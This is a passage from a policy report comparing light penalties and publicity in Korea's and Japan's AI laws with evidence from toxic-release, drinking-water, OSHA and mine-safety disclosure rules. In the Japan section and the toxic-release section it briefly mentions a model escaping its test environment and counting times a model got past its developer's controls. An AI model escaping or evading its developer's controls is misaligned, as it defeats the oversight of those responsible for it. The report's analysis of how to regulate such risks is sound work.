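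A foreign company must name a representative in Korea if it meets any one of four conditions, which the lawyer 이수경 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, sets out:

- revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, which the law firm Cooley (2026) converts to more than $681 million
- at least 10 billion won of revenue from AI services
- an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year
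- an earlier fine for disobeying a ministry order.

The representative submits the safety results for the largest models, asks the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact, and helps keep the safety documents for high-impact systems accurate. If the representative breaks the law in doing this, the company is liable.

The table combines the sanctions described by Shin & Kim, 이수경 and Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*.

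| Breach | What the ministry can do first | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No advance notice to users | Fine the company | Up to 30 million won |
| No label on AI output | Order a correction | Up to 30 million won for ignoring the order |
| Neglected safety duties | Investigate, then order the company to stop or correct the breach | Up to 30 million won for ignoring the order |
| No local representative | Fine the company | 20 million won, whether it is the first breach or the third |

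A developer that skips its safety work therefore pays no fine unless it also defies an order. Obeying an order to stop could cost a company far more than the fine of about $20,000 for defying it. According to PYMNTS, the ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so companies risked no fine in 2026.

### Who named a representative

By 7 August 2026, only Anthropic had both named a representative and completed its filing, according to *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이나연, 2026). Google had applied and was correcting its application, while OpenAI had not finished. The ministry planned to meet the foreign companies before the end of the year to hear why they were late and urge them to file.

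Cost can hardly explain the delay, since the filing consists of a name, an address, a phone number and an email address, which the company must also post online. Google and OpenAI had already named representatives under Korea's privacy law. But both were among sixteen companies that had Korean subsidiaries and named a law firm or another entity instead, and the privacy regulator advised them to name their subsidiaries.

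People in the industry gave 이나연 two explanations. The large companies had been discussing the act with the government since before it took effect, so naming a formal contact did not seem urgent. Some may also have been waiting for the final rules, because a bill introduced in May would favor Korean subsidiaries as representatives and require a permanent contact. It was reasonable for companies to wait so they wouldn't have to file twice, but waiting also cost them nothing.

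Appointing a representative is one duty that a small fine could enforce, because complying is cheap. If a law firm charged $5,000 to act as representative (an invented figure), a fine of 20 million won, or about $13,600, would be enough to make a company comply, provided the company was sure to be fined. The company might still hesitate, because a representative gives Korean officials someone to question and makes the company answerable for that person's mistakes.

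The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, but a rush of filings that month would be hard to interpret. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korea's Fair Trade Commission requires Google, OpenAI and other large platforms to name representatives under a separate consumer law by 21 January. A company that has to find a representative for one law can easily use the same one for the other.

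A company without a representative may still be following the act's other duties. Google and OpenAI were already marking AI-generated images before 2026, so labels on their products are weak evidence of the act's influence. The safety results are even harder to assess, because developers send them to the ministry and because California and the EU already require similar documents from the same companies. This evidence does not show that any foreign developer changed how it tests or limits its models because of the Korean act.

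Shortly before the act took effect, the Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, surveyed AI startups and found that 98% were unprepared to comply. Startups that wanted softer rules had some reason to say they were unprepared, and the survey can't show what they did afterwards.

### Japan's power to ask

Only one of the Japanese act's 28 articles, Article 7, is in substance addressed to companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026). It tells businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures. Article 16 lets the government gather information, analyze cases in which improper uses of AI have infringed people's rights, and respond with guidance and advice. The government may also publish relevant information, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Voluntary guidelines supply most of the detail.

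The expert panel that proposed this approach in December 2024 worried that excessive regulation would hold back innovation. It wanted the government to be able to ask domestic and foreign companies for information, and wanted binding rules only where voluntary action could not be expected, according to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024).

#### The questions about Grok

Before they passed the act, legislators asked about sexual deepfakes. The minister Minoru Kiuchi replied in May 2025 that if existing law could not easily deal with a case, the government would investigate under Article 16 and then give guidance or advice, according to the record in 国会まるごとナビ's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*.

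In January 2026, for example, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. The Japanese government questioned X, the social network that hosts Grok, about the images. That month X announced it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Japan can't take much credit for this. In the same month, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Japan is one of X's largest markets, so its questions may have added to the pressure, but X had strong reasons to act without them.

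How well the company dealt with the problem is also disputed. ITmedia NEWS's *SpaceXをオレゴン州とバージニア州が提訴 Grokの性的画像生成で* (2026) reports that in November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. The two states allege that the company ignored safety and deceived consumers. X says it has strengthened its protections.

#### The companies that did not cooperate

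The clearest evidence about Article 16 comes from the government's review of the act. On 18 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group wrote that the state had conducted inquiries under the article and that some companies had not cooperated, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The group did not name the companies or the inquiries, so outsiders cannot tell whether X was one of them or how many companies cooperated.

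Members of the group had already discussed the weakness in October. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports that one member said voluntary information-gathering worked in some places and not in others, and another said some disclosures might now need binding rules. A member also pointed out that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been infringed, whereas Kiuchi had spoken of cases where they *might* be. If that reading of Article 16 is right, the government would have little basis for asking about a model that had escaped its test environment but not yet hurt anyone, much as SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack.

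Publicity is supposed to make up for the lack of fines, but it can't damage a company's reputation if the government doesn't name the company. Officials may have weakened their only sanction by withholding names to preserve cooperative relationships with companies.

#### Publicity through a voluntary code

Japan has gone further in naming companies under a separate code on AI and intellectual property, which carries no penalties. Companies that accept the code either follow each principle or explain why they don't, and the Cabinet Office publishes a list of these companies. The lawyer 渡邉 (2026), in *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード*, advises companies that they can't ignore the code, because customers and business partners can see how they responded.

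Five companies, including Google, filed on 26 October 2026, the first day the government accepted filings. *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Google and the Japanese company ABEJA said they would not answer copyright owners' queries about individual web addresses in their training data. Officials do not review the filings. The prospect of appearing on a list may have led Google to file, but it did not get copyright owners the answer they would find most useful. The summaries that AB 2013 requires do not give them that answer either. Google's open refusal still told them more than a vague summary would have.

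### Ministries, markets and public contracts

A company might obey a law without fines because it needs a ministry's goodwill in other matters. In Korea, close dealings with the ministry seem to have made companies less likely to follow the representative rule, because those that could already talk to officials saw less need for a formal channel. Officials may have learned a lot from these informal talks, but the public can't check, and the talks continue only if both sides want them to.

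Access to a growing market is a plausible motive for Anthropic's filing. *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동* (이나연, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened its Seoul office in June 2026, when an executive called Korea one of the world's fastest-growing markets. Less than two months later, Anthropic was the only company to have completed the filing. But Google and OpenAI also had Korean subsidiaries and were late, so a stake in the market was not enough by itself to make companies file on time. They had little reason to think they would lose access by filing late.

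Public contracts could provide a stronger incentive. Korea's rules include priority in public procurement, according to 财闻's *韩国AI监管法规正式实施，AI产业迎来大考* (2026), but the article lists this as support for the industry and does not mention rewarding safety. If a government bought AI only from companies that had filed their safety results, developers would have a commercial reason to comply, whatever the size of the fine.

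### Keeping investment, and Japan's change of course

Supporters of light penalties mainly fear losing investment. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that broad definitions and blunt triggers in the Korean act could constrain innovation. Korea's science minister promised in April 2025 to keep regulation to a minimum, according to the US International Trade Administration, which still warned of a possible challenge for American companies. Companies may also tell a government more if they don't expect to be fined for what they admit.

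Korea's act did not stop Anthropic from opening an office there, but that doesn't show that larger fines would have. American developers also have offices in the EU, where the fines are far larger. The argument about cooperation is stronger in principle, because a company that fears no penalty has less to lose by answering questions. But such a company can also ignore the questions without risk, and the Japanese refusals are evidence against the argument.

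Light penalties can also be unfair to domestic companies, because officials can enforce rules against them more easily than against foreign ones. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese developer SB Intuitions told the working group that rules that did not reach foreign providers would leave the burden on domestic companies.

Japan now plans to add penalties. On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report. The working group's outline would also require providers of powerful AI to take safety measures and report serious harm, and would cover foreign services with a certain amount of use in Japan. Much as in Korea, a provider would face a penalty only if it refused to provide a report or disobeyed the government, not simply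 for neglecting safety.

Japan's maximum fine would be 100 million yen, about $628,000, according to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site. That is less than SB 53's maximum and equals about eight minutes of OpenAI's revenue. Faisal also reports on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year. Prison is as serious for an executive of a rich company as for anyone else, but Japan would struggle to imprison an executive who is in San Francisco.

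Developers disagree about how much they should have to report. Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported mandatory incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google wanted to limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. California's legislators accepted a similar limit for some incidents.

Japan changed course only partly because of the refusals. The working group also cited growing fears of AI-assisted attacks and the laws already in force in California and the EU. But the 2024 panel had reserved binding rules for cases where voluntary action could not be expected, and the refusals gave the government evidence that this was such a case.

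## Public reports on toxic releases and drinking water

The AI laws described so far are mostly less than two years old, and nobody has measured their effect on safety. Researchers have had much longer to study two American rules that make organizations publish pollution figures. The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires manufacturing plants to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. Since 1999, water suppliers have had to produce a yearly report for their customers on drinking water quality.

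Congress required companies to report toxic releases after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 2,000 people in 1984. The duty to report routine releases was a last-minute addition to the law, according to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001). The resulting public inventory set no limits on releases, and neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest in it, because publishing information seemed weak next to pollution limits backed by strict penalties.

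The 1986 act that created the Toxics Release Inventory allowed civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation for failing to report, and it counted each day as a separate violation. A plant that left one chemical unreported for a year could in theory owe about $9.1 million, and a company with ten plants that each left out ten chemicals could owe more than $900 million. Citizens could also sue plants that failed to file. The inventory is therefore weak evidence that a trivial fine can make companies report. It is better evidence on whether publishing unfavorable figures changes companies' conduct, because the act did not penalize the releases themselves.

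### The fall in reported releases

Graham and Miller say that between 1988 and 1999, reported releases fell 46% for the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout the period. They fell 37% in the first five years, 10% in the next five and 4% in the last year. Manufacturing output rose 48% between 1991 and 1999 while releases fell 28%, so releases per unit of output roughly halved. Releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell faster than the total in the late 1990s.

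The total amount of toxic waste that plants produced still rose 5% between 1991 and 1999, but they recycled or treated more of it instead of releasing it. EPA officials thought the decline in releases slowed partly because manufacturers had made the cheap changes first. That is plausible, but changes in how plants estimated their releases would also have been cheap and would also have come early.

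### Share prices and what companies did next

The first figures on toxic releases came out in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, tested whether journalists and investors learned anything new from them. Print journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. Across more than 400 publicly traded companies, the average company's stock was worth $4.1 million less on the day of publication than the market's overall movement would have predicted.

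This is a small loss for a company worth billions, and not all of it is a reputational penalty. Investors who learned that a plant released more toxic chemicals than they had thought could reasonably expect cleanup bills, lawsuits or stricter permits.

Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information As Regulation* that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen the most later cut their releases more than others in their industries. Comparing companies within an industry removes causes that affected the whole industry equally. But a company with unusually high releases in one year will tend to report lower ones later, whatever its investors do. The companies also supplied the figures themselves, and those whose shares had fallen the most had the strongest reason to lower those figures by any available means.

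*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a California Law Review article, argues that disclosure rules work through legal mechanisms rather than persuasion or economic pressure. Konar and Cohen's result is some evidence against this but does not settle the question.

### Other reasons for the decline

Releases to air, which made up more than half of the total, fell 61% between 1988 and 1999, but Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* notes that relatively little research has evaluated the air rules that followed, partly because detailed data are missing. Researchers therefore cannot separate the effect of those rules from the effect of the inventory.

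*What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior from the TRI* explains that a plant that changes its materials or production process to meet an air or water law may also release less of a chemical that the law doesn't regulate. Leaving out every chemical that those laws cover therefore would not solve the problem. Bui's study of petroleum refineries, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, concludes that disclosure may have contributed to the decline in releases but was not its only cause.

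State laws also contributed. Research on about 31,000 plants, summarized by EPA, found larger reductions at plants required by state law to manage their pollution more systematically. Such laws typically require plants to study their chemical use and plan how to reduce it, but don't order particular cuts. The finding is encouraging for light regulation in general, but it makes the inventory's own effect harder to isolate.

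A few plants can also move the totals. Graham and Miller report that three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in discharges to surface water. One had closed, another was running below capacity because of weak demand, and the third had installed equipment under a legal settlement with EPA. Discharges to water were less than 1% of all releases by 1999, but 50 of about 21,000 plants were also responsible for 31% of the overall total.

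Companies gave mixed accounts of their motives. Kraft, Abel and Stephan cite two surveys in a paper for EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). In one, plants most often cited regulatory compliance and employee health as reasons for reducing releases. In the other, more than half of corporate leaders acknowledged that pressure from community activists had affected their companies.

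Later declines are even harder to credit to disclosure. Releases fell 24% between 2005 and 2015, but EPA's *TRI National Analysis 2015* (2017) attributes this mainly to power companies switching away from coal and installing pollution controls.

### Plants that dropped out of the figures

A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. If a plant cuts its use of a solvent from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, its reported releases of that solvent fall to zero, though its real releases may hardly change. As with New York's hiring audits, outsiders can't tell whether a plant that files no report is clean, exempt or breaking the law.

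Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, estimated the size of this error in Massachusetts, where plants must also report how much of each chemical they use. The details below come from an earlier version of the study, published under the name Snyder in the EPA proceedings. Plants stopped reporting a chemical in 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999. They explained about a third of these cases, and in two-thirds of the explained cases they were still using the chemical in amounts below the threshold. Snyder predicted the reasons for the unexplained cases, then estimated the missing releases under three assumptions. The table gives the resulting estimates of the fall in releases from 1991 to 1999.

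| Assumed releases after a plant dropped below the threshold | Fall in all releases | Fall in releases at the plant's own site |
|---|---|---|
| None, as the published totals imply | 54% | 71% |
| Shrinking at the average rate for plants still reporting | 36% | 65% |
| Unchanged forever | 31% | 38% |

Bennear's headline finding, that up to 40% of the reported decline may be an artifact, comes from the last row. That figure is a deliberate worst case, since a plant that uses less of a chemical will often release less of it too. Counting only the plants that said they had dropped below the threshold lowers the share to about 15%.

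Rankings of plants were distorted more than trends were. In the worst case, 45% of plants were in the wrong quarter of the ranking. Two-thirds of the plants that seemed among the cleanest did not belong there, compared with about a quarter of those that seemed among the dirtiest. A journalist could therefore trust a list of the worst polluters more than a company's claim to be one of the cleanest.

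### Figures that did not match measurements

Plants often calculate their releases instead of measuring them. In one method the National Academies describe, a plant subtracts the amount of a chemical in its finished products from the amount it purchased. If it buys 1,000,000 pounds and its products contain 980,000, it reports a release of 20,000. A 1% error in the amount purchased would change the reported release by half. A plant could also halve its reported releases by calculating them more accurately, without releasing any less of the chemical.

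de Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reports with readings from EPA's air monitors. Measured concentrations did not always fall by similar amounts when reported emissions dropped sharply. Monitors also pick up pollution from sources that don't report to the inventory, so a mismatch does not prove that a plant's report was false.

Their second test used Benford's law, which says that in many kinds of naturally occurring figures, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who guess or invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit it, which suggested that plants were not estimating those emissions accurately. Both chemicals were heavily regulated, so plants may have had more to lose from reporting honest figures. This legal exposure is e in the deterrence comparison.

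Errors can also make pollution look worse than it is. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it did not exist. Publishing the data on EPA's website had not ensured that it was correct.

### How much of the decline survives

Toxic releases almost certainly fell. If the worst-case error from Massachusetts applied nationally, the 46% decline would shrink to about 28%, or to about 39% with the 15% error. These adjusted figures are only illustrations. Snyder warned against extrapolating from Massachusetts because the average plant there reported about 23,000 pounds of releases, compared with about 166,000 elsewhere. The adjusted figures also don't correct for bad estimates by plants that kept reporting.

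It is much less certain how much of the reduction disclosure caused. No national record existed before the inventory, and all the plants it covered had to start reporting at the same time, so there was no obvious group to compare them with. Publication probably prompted some real reductions, particularly cheap ones in the early years, and other laws and business decisions probably account for a large part of the rest.

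### The drinking water reports

The drinking water rule allows a better test. Under EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1998), every community water supplier must prepare a yearly report of the contaminants it has detected and any violations of federal standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail them the report. Smaller suppliers have lighter duties, such as making a copy available.

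Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, used this cutoff to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared changes in yearly violations:

effect of mailing = change at suppliers that had to mail − change at suppliers that did not

The subtraction removes anything that affected all suppliers equally, such as a wet year. Larger suppliers may also have been improving faster because they had more staff and money, so the researchers allowed violations to vary smoothly with size. A supplier with 10,500 customers should be just slightly better equipped than one with 9,500, but only the larger one has to mail its report. An abrupt difference at the cutoff therefore suggests that having to mail the report had an effect.

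Before 1998, the larger suppliers committed about one violation every two years. Having to mail the reports cut their total violations by 30% to 44%, to roughly one every three years. Violations that threatened health fell by 40% to 57%, according to the researchers' summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States*, extended the work to 46,900 suppliers nationwide. Their clearest result came from a lower cutoff of 500 customers. Suppliers above it had to publish their reports, for example in a local newspaper, while smaller ones only had to provide them on request. After the rule took effect, average yearly health violations fell by 0.023 at suppliers above the cutoff and rose by about 0.016 at similar suppliers below it. The difference of 0.039 is about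 a third of the average for suppliers that had to publish, and the effect lasted through the four years studied.

Baker and colleagues could no longer detect the national effect when they left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and let violations vary more flexibly with size. States also failed to report about a quarter of health violations correctly to EPA. Some suppliers may have timed or chosen their samples to avoid finding a violation, as earlier research had observed, which the national data could not show. The researchers did check whether suppliers had simply added more disinfectant, which kills microbes but can create carcinogens, and found no rise in violations for those by-products.

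Despite these problems, the water studies are better evidence than the inventory's totals because they have a comparison group and because tests using false start dates before 1998 found no effect.

### Why suppliers improved when customers couldn't leave

Almost all water suppliers are local monopolies. Customers can buy bottled water, but drinking accounts for perhaps 3% of household use, so switching would barely reduce a supplier's sales. Something other than lost sales must have caused the effect.

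In their summary, Bennear and Olmstead favored political pressure as the explanation. Customers who learn of a violation can complain to local officials, and managers may fix problems before that happens. Bennear and Olmstead doubted that suppliers had learned anything from their own reports, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state.

The national study suggests that politics was not the cause. If it were, one might expect suppliers to respond more where customers were richer, better educated or more likely to vote for Democrats, but Baker and colleagues found no consistent sign of this. Mailing the reports also had no clear extra effect in their main comparison, though it had seemed decisive in Massachusetts. The researchers now think suppliers probably learned how to prevent violations and improved their processes, but the study had no data on those processes.

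Both explanations may be partly right. The national study measured politics and income by county, which is a crude guide to who complains to a particular supplier. A manager who already knows about a violation may still not have worked out how to prevent the next one, and having to explain it in public is a new reason to do so. That manager may be embarrassed even if few customers read the report. Few may have understood it. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Poor accessibility of water utilities’ consumer confidence reports* describes a later review in which 268 reports scored poorly for accessibility.

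This is the most hopeful finding in either body of research for regulating AI developers, because it suggests that a disclosure duty can work even if customers don't read the documents and switch providers. But the water reports publicized violations of limits that regulators could already enforce, and SB 53 sets no such limits on how dangerous a model may be.

### What made the figures useful

Every plant in the inventory reports its releases of the same listed chemicals, in pounds, on the same form. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense used those reports to build Scorecard, a website that let people rank polluters by state or county. It cost about $450,000 to create. According to Graham and Miller, the president of the chemical manufacturers' association warned members almost immediately that they would have to make further cuts. Nobody could build such a site from AI safety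 frameworks, because Zhu had to compare their commitments one at a time to find out what had changed.

Comparable numbers can still mislead. The inventory's totals count a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen, so a plant could cut its total by switching to a smaller amount of a more dangerous chemical. The numbers also have to stay detailed. *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, warned that EPA's looser reporting rules could reduce the information available to many communities.

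Both rules also set a yearly deadline, so a plant can't wait for a good year to report, and anyone can look for the new figures at the same time each year. SB 53 instead requires developers to publish transparency reports when they release a model, and most of the attention then is on what the model can do.

Local readers seem to have influenced toxic releases. Kraft, Abel and Stephan found that states where more people belonged to conservation groups had a higher ratio of plants reducing releases to plants increasing them. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants and found that having more newspapers nearby led to more coverage of a plant's emissions and to lower emissions. People who live near a plant have an obvious interest in its emissions, and they know which politician to call. A frontier developer's risks are spread across the world, so no local group has the same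 reason to watch it.

The inventory was weakest on independent checks. EPA reviews submissions for errors and can take enforcement action, according to its *TRI Data Quality*, but it can't measure what leaves every plant. But Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that lead figures became more accurate after EPA tightened the reporting rule for lead in 2001.

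The nearest AI equivalent to pounds of a chemical released might be a yearly count of the times a model got past its developer's controls. California's allegation that OpenAI did not disclose incidents shows how much attention a simple count can attract. It also shows why someone outside the company would have to check the count, since a developer could otherwise lower it by changing what counts as an incident.

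## Publicity for safety violations and its cost to companies

EPA publishes the toxic release figures of every plant that reports. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began to publicize only the worst violators, a policy that David Michaels, who headed the agency, called "regulation by shaming". If an employer's fine exceeded a cutoff, OSHA sent local newspapers and trade publications a press release that named the employer and described what inspectors had found.

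OSHA's fines alone gave most employers little to fear. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of workplaces in 2016, and a few years earlier the average inspection led to about $4,600 in fines. At those rates, a typical workplace would pay less than $50 a year on average. OSHA's press releases are therefore a good test of whether publicity can deter companies when fines are too small to do so.

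### The comparison around the cutoff

Employers that OSHA publicized had worse safety records than others, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing employers with fines just above and just below OSHA's cutoff for press releases, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Where the cutoff was $40,000, an employer fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was more likely to issue a press release about the first. OSHA also did not disclose the cutoff, so employers could not bargain their fines down to just below it.

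Johnson was mainly interested in the neighbors. He looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same industry, within five kilometers of the fined employer, over the next three years. The calculation appears in a 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*:

effect of a press release = difference in neighbors' violations at the cutoff / difference in the chance of a press release

Neighbors of employers just above the cutoff for a press release had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than neighbors of employers just below it. But OSHA's regional offices did not follow the rule consistently, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 implies that a press release led to about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73% drop from the comparison group's average of 2.36.

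The result passed several checks. Johnson found no effect at made-up cutoffs. Before 2009, only some regions used the $40,000 rule, and the effect appeared only in those regions. The effect was also about the same when he counted only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. He needed this check because a press release might also change how often workers complain, and so which workplaces get inspected.

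The effect shrank with distance, to about 36% within ten kilometers and about 30% within fifty, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Workplaces in other industries did not improve, however close they were.

Johnson estimates in the published paper that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more, counting only workplaces within five kilometers. The published figure seems to be higher because it includes workplaces up to fifty kilometers away. Johnson's 2022 slides on *Regulation by Shaming* report that these workplaces improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. Both figures depend on other researchers' estimates of what an inspection achieves, so the exact number matters less than the fact that a press release costs almost nothing.

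Serious accidents also seem to have fallen, but the draft's estimate is too large to take literally. Groups of workplaces near an employer just above the cutoff had 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or several workers going to the hospital. Because crossing the cutoff made a press release only about a quarter more likely, each press release would have had to prevent more accidents than normally happened. Such accidents are rare, so chance probably inflated the estimate.

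Employers on either side of the cutoff paid nearly the same fine, so publicity made the difference. Of these cases, this is the best evidence that a regulator can get a large effect from a small penalty. Frontier developers might be even more sensitive to news about each other, since there are few of them and many are based in the same area.

OSHA publicized violations after its inspectors had visited the site, found particular hazards such as missing guardrails, and imposed a fine. SB 53, by contrast, does not assign anyone to inspect developers, and California does not appear to have announced a violation of the act. A watchdog group's complaint also gets news coverage, but the company can dispute it, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

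### Whom the employers were worried about

Johnson found little evidence that employers improved because the press releases made them expect an inspection. Managers who thought OSHA was cracking down on the hazards in a press release would likely have fixed those hazards first, but other violations fell at least as much. The publicized employers also seem to have improved more than employers just below the cutoff, who had also just been inspected and fined, but this result comes from a small sample.

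Workers' reactions are a more likely explanation. An employee who reads that a nearby plant is dangerous may ask about conditions at their own, and a manager may want to stay out of the next article. Johnson cites an older experiment by Viscusi and O'Connor, in which workers who learned about the hazards of their jobs wanted higher pay and were more likely to quit.

To test this, Johnson compared areas with strong and weak unions. Where unions were strong, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection at neighboring workplaces, including those without a union. It had no detectable effect where unions were weak. The 3.9 figure is probably an overestimate, because it is larger than the average number of violations in the whole comparison group, but the difference between areas with strong and weak unions is large.

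Places with strong unions differ in other ways, including their labor laws and politics, so the comparison does not prove that workers were the audience. Press releases also had larger effects in areas with robust local newspapers, according to Johnson's slides. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that the decline of unions and local news might make the policy less effective.

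Publicity also depends on who runs the agency. *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (Humber, 2025) reported in February 2025 that OSHA had issued no press releases since 16 January. The construction magazine ENR had described an earlier halt in enforcement press releases under the first Trump administration. By February 2026, OSHA's *News Releases* (2026) listed citations against employers again. Officials can therefore remove the penalty of bad publicity without changing the law or the fine. A legal requirement for companies to publish information themselves, like the one in SB 53, is harder for officials to suspend, but companies describe themselves more favorably than regulators do.

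### Mine-safety records in financial reports

OSHA's press releases gave people mostly new information, whereas the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law mainly about financial regulation, made some mining companies repeat information that was already public. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration was posting mines' safety records on its website, but Dodd-Frank required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to also include their mines' safety citations and injuries in their quarterly and annual financial reports. These companies also had to file a separate notice whenever inspectors issued an "imminent danger order", which signals an especially serious breach.

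The Dodd-Frank Act requires SEC-registered companies that operate mines to include the mines' safety records in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners were not covered by the rule. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the covered mines, relative to the others, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* Productivity fell by 0.9%.

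The fall in productivity is a cost, but it also makes the safety improvement more believable, because a company that only rewrote its reports would have had no reason to produce less. Government inspectors issue the citations, which makes them better evidence than the pollution figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which companies report themselves. The injury figures are weaker evidence than the citations because mine operators report their own injuries.

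In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion killed 29 miners at a listed company's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. This weakens the comparison, because the disaster may have put more pressure on other listed companies than on private ones, independently of their financial reports.

#### Why repetition could matter

Investors reacted when companies repeated safety information in SEC filings. Mutual funds' ownership of a company fell more than twice as much when the company reported an imminent danger order in an SEC filing as when the order appeared only on the mine agency's website. Funds that specialize in socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly. Chicago Booth also reports that the median share-price reaction to a citation was 1.4 percentage points worse if the company had filed it with the SEC. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities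 Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, reported that companies lost an average of only 0.39% of their value after an imminent danger order. These two price figures measure different things, but investors' reaction was probably modest.

Christensen and colleagues call SEC filings "the billboards of the financial community". Investors read them routinely, while few would search a mine agency's website or know how to interpret what they found there. The filings may also have influenced companies from within, because senior executives have to certify their company's financial reports. A chief executive who had never looked at a mine's citations might now see them every quarter. Something similar happened when chief executives had to sign reports on toxic pollution.

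An AI developer's system cards and safety frameworks are also public documents that few investors read. Requiring a listed developer to include its safety incidents in its financial reports would cost little, and the mining study suggests it could change conduct even if the incidents were already public. Frontier AI would first need a standard way to count incidents across companies, which mining already has.

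Such a rule would also miss companies that don't file with the SEC. Woody criticizes the mining rule for this in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, since it covered only 151 owners in the study and left other miners no better protected. She also objects that using securities law for social ends stretches "materiality", meaning what a reasonable investor needs to know. That objection is weaker for frontier developers, because a serious safety failure could plausibly destroy much of the company's value.

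### Measuring the loss beyond the fine

Researchers usually estimate a reputational penalty from the share price. They can't use the raw change, because the whole market may have moved on the same day, so they calculate an abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share price usually moves with the market, and α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from trading data from before the announcement.

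Suppose β is 1.2 and α is zero. On the day a regulator announces a sanction, the market falls 1% and the company's shares fall 4%. The shares would normally have fallen 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −2.8%. If the company was worth £10 billion, investors think the news cost it £280 million. Subtracting a £15 million fine and £15 million in compensation leaves £250 million, which researchers treat as the reputational loss.

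The remainder can also reflect investors' expectations that the company will face further lawsuits or lose profits from whatever it was doing wrong. In the United States, news of an investigation, the charges, the fine and private lawsuits often comes out over several years, which makes the calculation much harder.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided most of these problems by studying Britain between 2001 and 2011. Its financial regulators normally said nothing until they had finished a case, then announced the misconduct and the fine together. Private lawsuits rarely followed. Of 341 cases, 83 involved listed companies. The researchers excluded those in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or other events made the effect hard to isolate, which left 40. The table gives their results for the three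 days around each announcement, as a percentage of the company's market value.

| Who was harmed | Cases | Abnormal return | Fine and compensation | Loss beyond these payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | 2.31% |
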